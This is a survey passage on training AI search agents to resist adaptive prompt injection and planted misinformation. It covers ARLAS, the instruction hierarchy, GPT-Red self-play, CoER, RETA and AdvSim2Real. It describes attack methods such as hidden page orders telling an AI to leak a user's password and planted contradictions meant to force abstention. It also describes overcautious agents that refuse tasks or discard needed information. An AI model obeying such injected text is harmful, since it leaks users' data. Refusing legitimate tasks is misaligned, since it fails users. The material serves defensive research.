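### Attackers that adapt

Both methods train the agent under conditions the developer chose in advance, but a real attacker can study the trained agent and change tactics. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a language model that improves its attacks over several rounds. Each attack strategy includes a written description of how to forge a document, the strategy's past success rate, and the types of question it works on.

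In each round, the attacker compares attempts that misled the search agent with attempts that failed, and a language model uses the differences to write new strategies. The attacker keeps the more successful strategies but limits near-copies. The defending agent's prompt then describes the strategies from the previous round, so the attacker has to succeed against an agent that has been told about them.

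Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent adopts the false answer or becomes unable to reach a conclusion. Their evolved attacks generally reduced accuracy more than the fixed attacks used for comparison. In many cases accuracy fell by much more than the share of answers that adopted the false claim, so counting only those answers would have missed much of the harm.

Planted contradictions are a particular concern for agents that learn to abstain. If a birth register shows where a singer was born, someone who wants to hide that answer could plant enough conflicting claims to make the agent give up, without having to convince it of a false birthplace. EchoSpec rewards abstention only when the evidence is missing, which should discourage this, but its training includes no attacks designed to cause needless abstention.

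Developers could apply the same process during training by repeatedly generating new attacks against the current agent and training on them. The false claims would then change as the agent learned to recognise them, which might make the agent rely less on familiar phrasing. Developers would have to check after every round that the right answer was still available and the reference answer still correct. Wang and colleagues update only the defender's prompt, not its parameters, so their experiments don't show whether training could keep up with the attacker.

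## Training against instructions hidden in web pages

Training an agent to resist instructions hidden in web pages takes less knowledge than training it to resist false claims, which requires the developer to know which claims are true. Software can usually check whether the agent followed a hidden instruction, and the right response is the same on every page.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple check of this kind, used in ARLAS, a method for training agents that operate websites. The agent's prompt contains invented private details, such as a password and an address, and software searches the agent's actions for any part of them. If the perfume shop's page told AI assistants to send it the user's password, this check would catch an agent that obeyed, without anyone having to rate the shop or know where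 the singer was born.

It is harder to check whether an agent obeyed the order in the earlier example, to stop searching and recommend the shop, because the agent might have recommended a good shop anyway. A clean check requires an order to do something that the user's task would never call for.

### One rule for every page

A web page has no authority to instruct the agent, however credible the page is. The developer can therefore reward the agent for resisting hidden instructions without having to score unrated sites, and bias in credibility ratings can't distort that reward. A user can ask the agent to follow instructions on a page, such as a shop's returns procedure, but the authority still comes from the user.

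*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to rank each source of text and, when two instructions conflict, follow the one from the higher-ranked source. It compares models without this training to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because they give a stranger's text the same authority as the owner's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a report from OpenAI, lists the ranks from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and tool responses. Search results are tool responses, so they rank last. The agent can still use the steps of a recipe that the user asked for, because they don't conflict with a higher-ranked instruction.

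*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between three levels of instructions, and that no published method has trained more than three or four levels. It proposes five levels and a training objective that gives more weight to worse violations. For a search agent, the most important boundary is between the user and the retrieved text, which even a short hierarchy includes.

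### Resisting the order and finishing the task

Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, but *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a prompt injection, the user's request is still legitimate. An agent that refuses to answer the birthplace question has resisted the perfume shop's order but failed the user. If agents were rewarded only for resistance, they could earn the full reward by refusing every task or ignoring every page.

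Developers therefore also reward the agent for finishing the user's task. ARLAS gives +1 for a finished task and −1 for either a leak or a failure. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for carrying out the attacker's order, even if the agent finishes the task. RETA, by He and colleagues, has separate reward terms for resisting the attack and finishing the task, and normalises each within the group before adding them, as in GDPO.

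The table shows the advantages these rewards would produce in an invented group of four rollouts, using GRPO's formula. (CoER actually uses a second model to predict the reward, and RETA has a further term for reasoning. The RETA column gives its two main terms equal weight.)

| Rollout | Resistance only | ARLAS | CoER | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists and finishes the task | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
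| Refuses the task (two rollouts) | 0.58 | −0.58 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Obeys the page, task unfinished | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.26 | −2.31 |

If training rewards only resistance, an agent gains as much by refusing a task as by finishing it. ARLAS corrects this but treats a refusal and a leak as equally bad, so an agent that is going to fail anyway loses nothing by leaking the password. CoER gives a safe failure a reward of −0.2 and obeying the attacker a reward of −1, so the agent has a reason to stop when a task looks dangerous. Suppose that continuing leads either to a safe finish, with probability p and a reward of 1, or to obeying the attacker. The expected reward from continuing is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is lower than −0.2 when p is below 40%, so the agent then does better to stop.

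### GPT-Red

A fixed collection of attacks soon stops teaching the agent anything new. Wallace and colleagues explain that models can overfit to the patterns in such a collection and remain vulnerable to an attacker who tries something else. Their answer is self-play, in which one model learns to attack while others learn to resist it. GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is the attacking model. Each round of training has seven steps:

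1. Software picks a task, such as a research question or a coding job, and one of several defending models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as sending out simulated private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Fixed rules and judge models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack scores 0.
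5. Software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns its reward if the defender carries out the order, and the defender earns its reward for resisting and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check keeps attacks realistic by letting the attacker change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. In a web search, the attacker can rewrite the text of one site but can't alter the search tool or the user's settings. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or format. Without these limits, the attacker could win by changing things that no web publisher controls, and the defender would learn little about real pages. Unlike most publishers, though, the attacker often has the advantage of seeing the probability the defender assigned to each word it wrote.

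In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders with different weaknesses made the attacker use a wider range of attacks. In a smaller experiment, they compared self-play with training against attackers that never learned. The defender improved fastest with self-play and ended up most robust.

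GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5 with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this training run the largest documented for safety. Most of its tasks were ordinary OpenAI training tasks with an attack inserted, so the defending models trained on the kinds of work they do for users. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, it succeeded more often than the human competitors had. It also achieved all three of its goals against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

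### GPT-5.6 on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI then included attacks from GPT-Red in the training of GPT-5.6. All the results below are the developer's own figures.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. To test it on less familiar attacks, they kept one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding out of training. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Some of the remaining failures come from grading errors and ambiguous tasks, which prevent any model from reaching 100%.

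GPT-5.6 did better in the competition scenarios. New attacks by GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when the model ran without the extra safeguards OpenAI adds to its products. None of the attacks that people wrote for the competition worked, though one was mistakenly graded as a success. In chats where the user is the attacker, robustness to one difficult class of attack rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 on the instruction hierarchy without self-play.

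These figures show a large improvement over earlier models, but they don't establish how well GPT-5.6 would resist a determined outside attacker. The model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the rate below 4% partly reflects its familiarity with that attacker. The human competitors wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to it.

### Four smaller methods

Academic and industrial researchers have tried similar training on open models. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict what a web page will show after each click, so neither the tasks nor the attacks need a working website.

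| Method | Training tasks | Attacks the agent meets | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | Operating simulated websites | From all earlier versions of the attacker | +1 for finishing, −1 for a leak or failure |
| RETA | Tool tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life | Successful attacks recorded against the untrained model | Separate terms for resisting, finishing and reasoning |
| CoER | Tool tasks in seven areas | From current and earlier attackers, sometimes several per task | 1 for a safe finish, −0.2 for a safe failure, −1 for obeying |
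| AdvSim2Real | Filling in forms on predicted pages | One per task, from current and earlier rounds | +1 for finishing, −1 for failing, 0 for a failure that avoids the attacker's chosen action |

AdvSim2Real also rewards the attacker differently, giving it credit only for turning a success into a failure. If the agent succeeds in three of four runs on a clean page, and the attack makes two of those three fail, the attacker earns 2/3, minus a penalty for repeating itself. It earns nothing for the fourth run, which failed without an attack.

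The next table shows percentages before and after training. The ARLAS figures are for the strongest attacker. The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks and attackers differ.

| Method and model | Attack success | Tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS, Gemma 3 12B | 55 → 37 | 15 → 33 | 38 → 56 |
| RETA, Qwen3-4B | 32.1 → 2.9 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 61.9 → 60.8 |
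| RETA, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2 → 3.8 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 48.5 → 45.4 |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3 → 0.2 | 61.1 → 76.5 | 77.9 → 80.5 |
| AdvSim2Real, Qwen3.5-4B, attackers from training | Not measured | 48.1 → 57.5 | 74.9 → 81.3 |
| AdvSim2Real, Qwen3.5-4B, new attacker | Not measured | 23.0 → 30.7 | 74.9 → 81.3 |

An agent could answer a user's question perfectly and still follow instructions hidden in a shop's web page. Zhang and colleagues found that, before CoER's training, the agent finished 61.1% of tasks under attack, but only 39.6% without also carrying out the attacker's order. After training, the two figures were 76.5% and 76.2%.

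ARLAS gained most of its resistance to attack from reinforcement learning. Imitating a larger model first raised task completion from 38% to 50% but lowered the strongest attacker's success rate only from 55% to 53%. Reinforcement learning then lowered that rate to 37%. Training against a pool of earlier attackers also helped. In a separate comparison, the strongest attacker succeeded 34% of the time against the full method and 41% against a version trained without the pool.

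Demonstrations contributed much more in CoER. Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 31.0%, and training against attackers that were also learning, along with their earlier versions, cut it to 25.8%. Zhang and colleagues then had two stronger models do the tasks while the trained attackers tried to mislead them. They kept the safe and successful attempts and trained the agent to imitate those attempts, which reduced attack success to 0.2%. In a matched comparison, attack success was 9.0% after training on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks and 0.25% after training on those collected under the trained attackers. Good demonstrations were also essential to EchoSpec's results with false claims.

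RETA's results show why the training attacks need variety. He and colleagues added attacks from an ordinary reward-seeking attacker to the training data, but most of these attacks followed two patterns. After training, the agent was more vulnerable to one unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore gives its attacker extra reward for strategies that differ from those it has already found.

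Some of the apparent robustness in AdvSim2Real is general competence. Training on ordinary tasks, without attacks, raised completion under the training attackers from 48.1% to 54.3%, which is two-thirds of the total gain. Completion rose by 7.7 points against the new attacker, Kimi-K3, but it also rose by 6.4 points without attacks, so the attacks still lowered the trained agent's completion rate by about 51 points. The only agent Hashmi and colleagues tested in a real browser was the one from the earlier, attack-free stage of training. They also didn't verify that each task was still possible after an attack, so some of the failures may have been unavoidable.

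### What adaptive attackers still achieve

An attacker who can watch an agent and revise the attack succeeds much more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest. He et al. measured the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each of several existing defences on Qwen3-4B. Averaged across the defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%.

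Tests with fixed attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to treat a prompt containing an injection as if it contained none. One trains the model to give the same output, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, matching outputs worked better against fixed attacks. But attackers trained specifically against each version succeeded 57.4% of the time against matched outputs and 37.0% against matched activations. Such attackers broke undefended models nearly every time. The tests used single prompts instead of agents, so the rates may differ for search agents.

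RETA's low attack success rates are based on few cases. The 2.9% rate represents 7 successes in 240 attempts, since He and colleagues ran six adaptive attacks on each of 40 tasks. The most effective attack succeeded on 3 of the 40 tasks.

CoER's rate of 0.2% also depends on the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues allowed eight attempts at each task, using four attackers not used in training, at least one attempt succeeded on 5.0% of tasks. On AgentLAB, a separate test in which GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, the success rate was 37.4% before training, 15.8% after reinforcement learning and 14.1% after the demonstrations. The demonstrations made little difference on AgentLAB, although they had nearly eliminated familiar attacks.

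Even if agents rarely obey hidden instructions after training, an attacker may still succeed often enough, because many agents can read the same web page. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.2% obey, the attacker succeeds 20 times. Limits on what an agent can do, such as requiring the user's approval before it sends private information, would therefore still be useful.

### The cost in usefulness

Three of the four methods left their agents better at ordinary tasks, but they also gave the agents practice at those tasks, which can hide any harm from the defensive training. In ARLAS, the fully trained agent finished 56% of tasks when nobody attacked it, while a version trained without a learning attacker finished 59%. This suggests that training against a learning attacker lowered the completion rate by about three percentage points.

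RETA's agents finished slightly fewer ordinary tasks after training, with losses of 1.1 and 3.1 points. The trade-off is larger when RETA is compared with Meta SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed attacks. On Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time against RETA and 12.5% against Meta SecAlign, but the agent finished only 55.8% of tasks under attack with RETA, compared with 69.2% with Meta SecAlign. RETA might therefore suit a company whose agent handles payments better than one whose agent only answers questions.

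In some of the failures He and colleagues examined, agents treated everything on a page as unusable, including information the user had asked for, and stopped early or left out details the task required. RETA's reasoning also takes extra time and doesn't always help. In some failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. The reward for reasoning doesn't depend on whether the next action follows from what the agent wrote.

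The loss in performance can also be uneven. In another test of CoER, safe completion of travel tasks dropped by 15 points between the reinforcement-learning stage and the finished agent, although the attack success rate did not change.

### False claims with no instruction

An agent that ignores the perfume shop's hidden instruction may still believe the hotel's articles about the singer's birthplace. The main tests of GPT-Red and the four smaller methods use planted instructions, so their results don't show whether the same training helps against false claims.

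Two tests of GPT-5.4 suggest that it resists injected instructions better than misinformation. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI used precursors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, which includes GPT-5.4. In Zhang and colleagues' test, adaptive injections succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 0.84% of the time. In the DRNoise test described earlier, a single false document changed 80.4% of the model's correct answers to the planted false answer. Misinformation was also harder to resist than injection in the SafeSearch results.

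Strong resistance to injected instructions therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to false claims. The training may still have had some effect on resistance to false claims, but nobody tested a copy of GPT-5.4 without it to find out. The two tests also differ in difficulty, and the attackers in CoER had trained against a much smaller model.

There are good reasons to expect little transfer. A planted order should have no effect on what the agent does, so a developer can train the agent to behave exactly as if the order weren't there, as Shah and colleagues do. But the agent searches in order to learn things, so the claims it reads on web pages should usually have some effect. Training it to ignore all claims would make it disregard the birth register along with the hotel's articles.

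RETA's reasoning term has the same limitation. Its judge model checks whether the agent identified any attempt to redirect it, and whether its next action follows from the user's request alone. An agent that reads the hotel's article and answers with the hotel's town passes both checks, because the article contains no instruction to identify and the user did ask for an answer. The task-completion term would penalise the wrong answer in training, but only if the training pages included false claims.

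Injection training may even encourage an agent to rely on pages that an attacker has edited. When GPT-Red replaces an image in the search results, it must preserve the facts that the user's task requires. This rule is sensible because the defender must be able to finish the task, but it also rewards the defender for relying on facts supplied by the attacker. That habit is appropriate for the perfume shop's page, which describes the fragrance accurately, but not for the hotel's page.

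Learning to reject the false statements that injections sometimes contain might make an agent more careful about other claims. The overcautious agents in RETA's failures seem to have distrusted information as well as instructions. But they rejected true information they needed, so this kind of transfer would reduce correct answers as well as deference.

To test whether injection training teaches an agent to judge claims or makes it more suspicious in general, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with instructions hidden in only one copy's pages, and then give both copies the true and false echoes that Yang and colleagues used. If the copy trained on hidden instructions learned to judge claims, it should accept fewer false echoes without losing accuracy on the true ones, but if it became more suspicious in general, it should reject more of both.

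A developer could also train against hidden instructions and false claims together by letting the attacker plant both. AdvSim2Real's reward for the attacker would not need to change, because it depends only on whether the agent goes from success to failure. As in other training on false claims, the developer would have to know the right answer and keep the attacker from removing the evidence for it.
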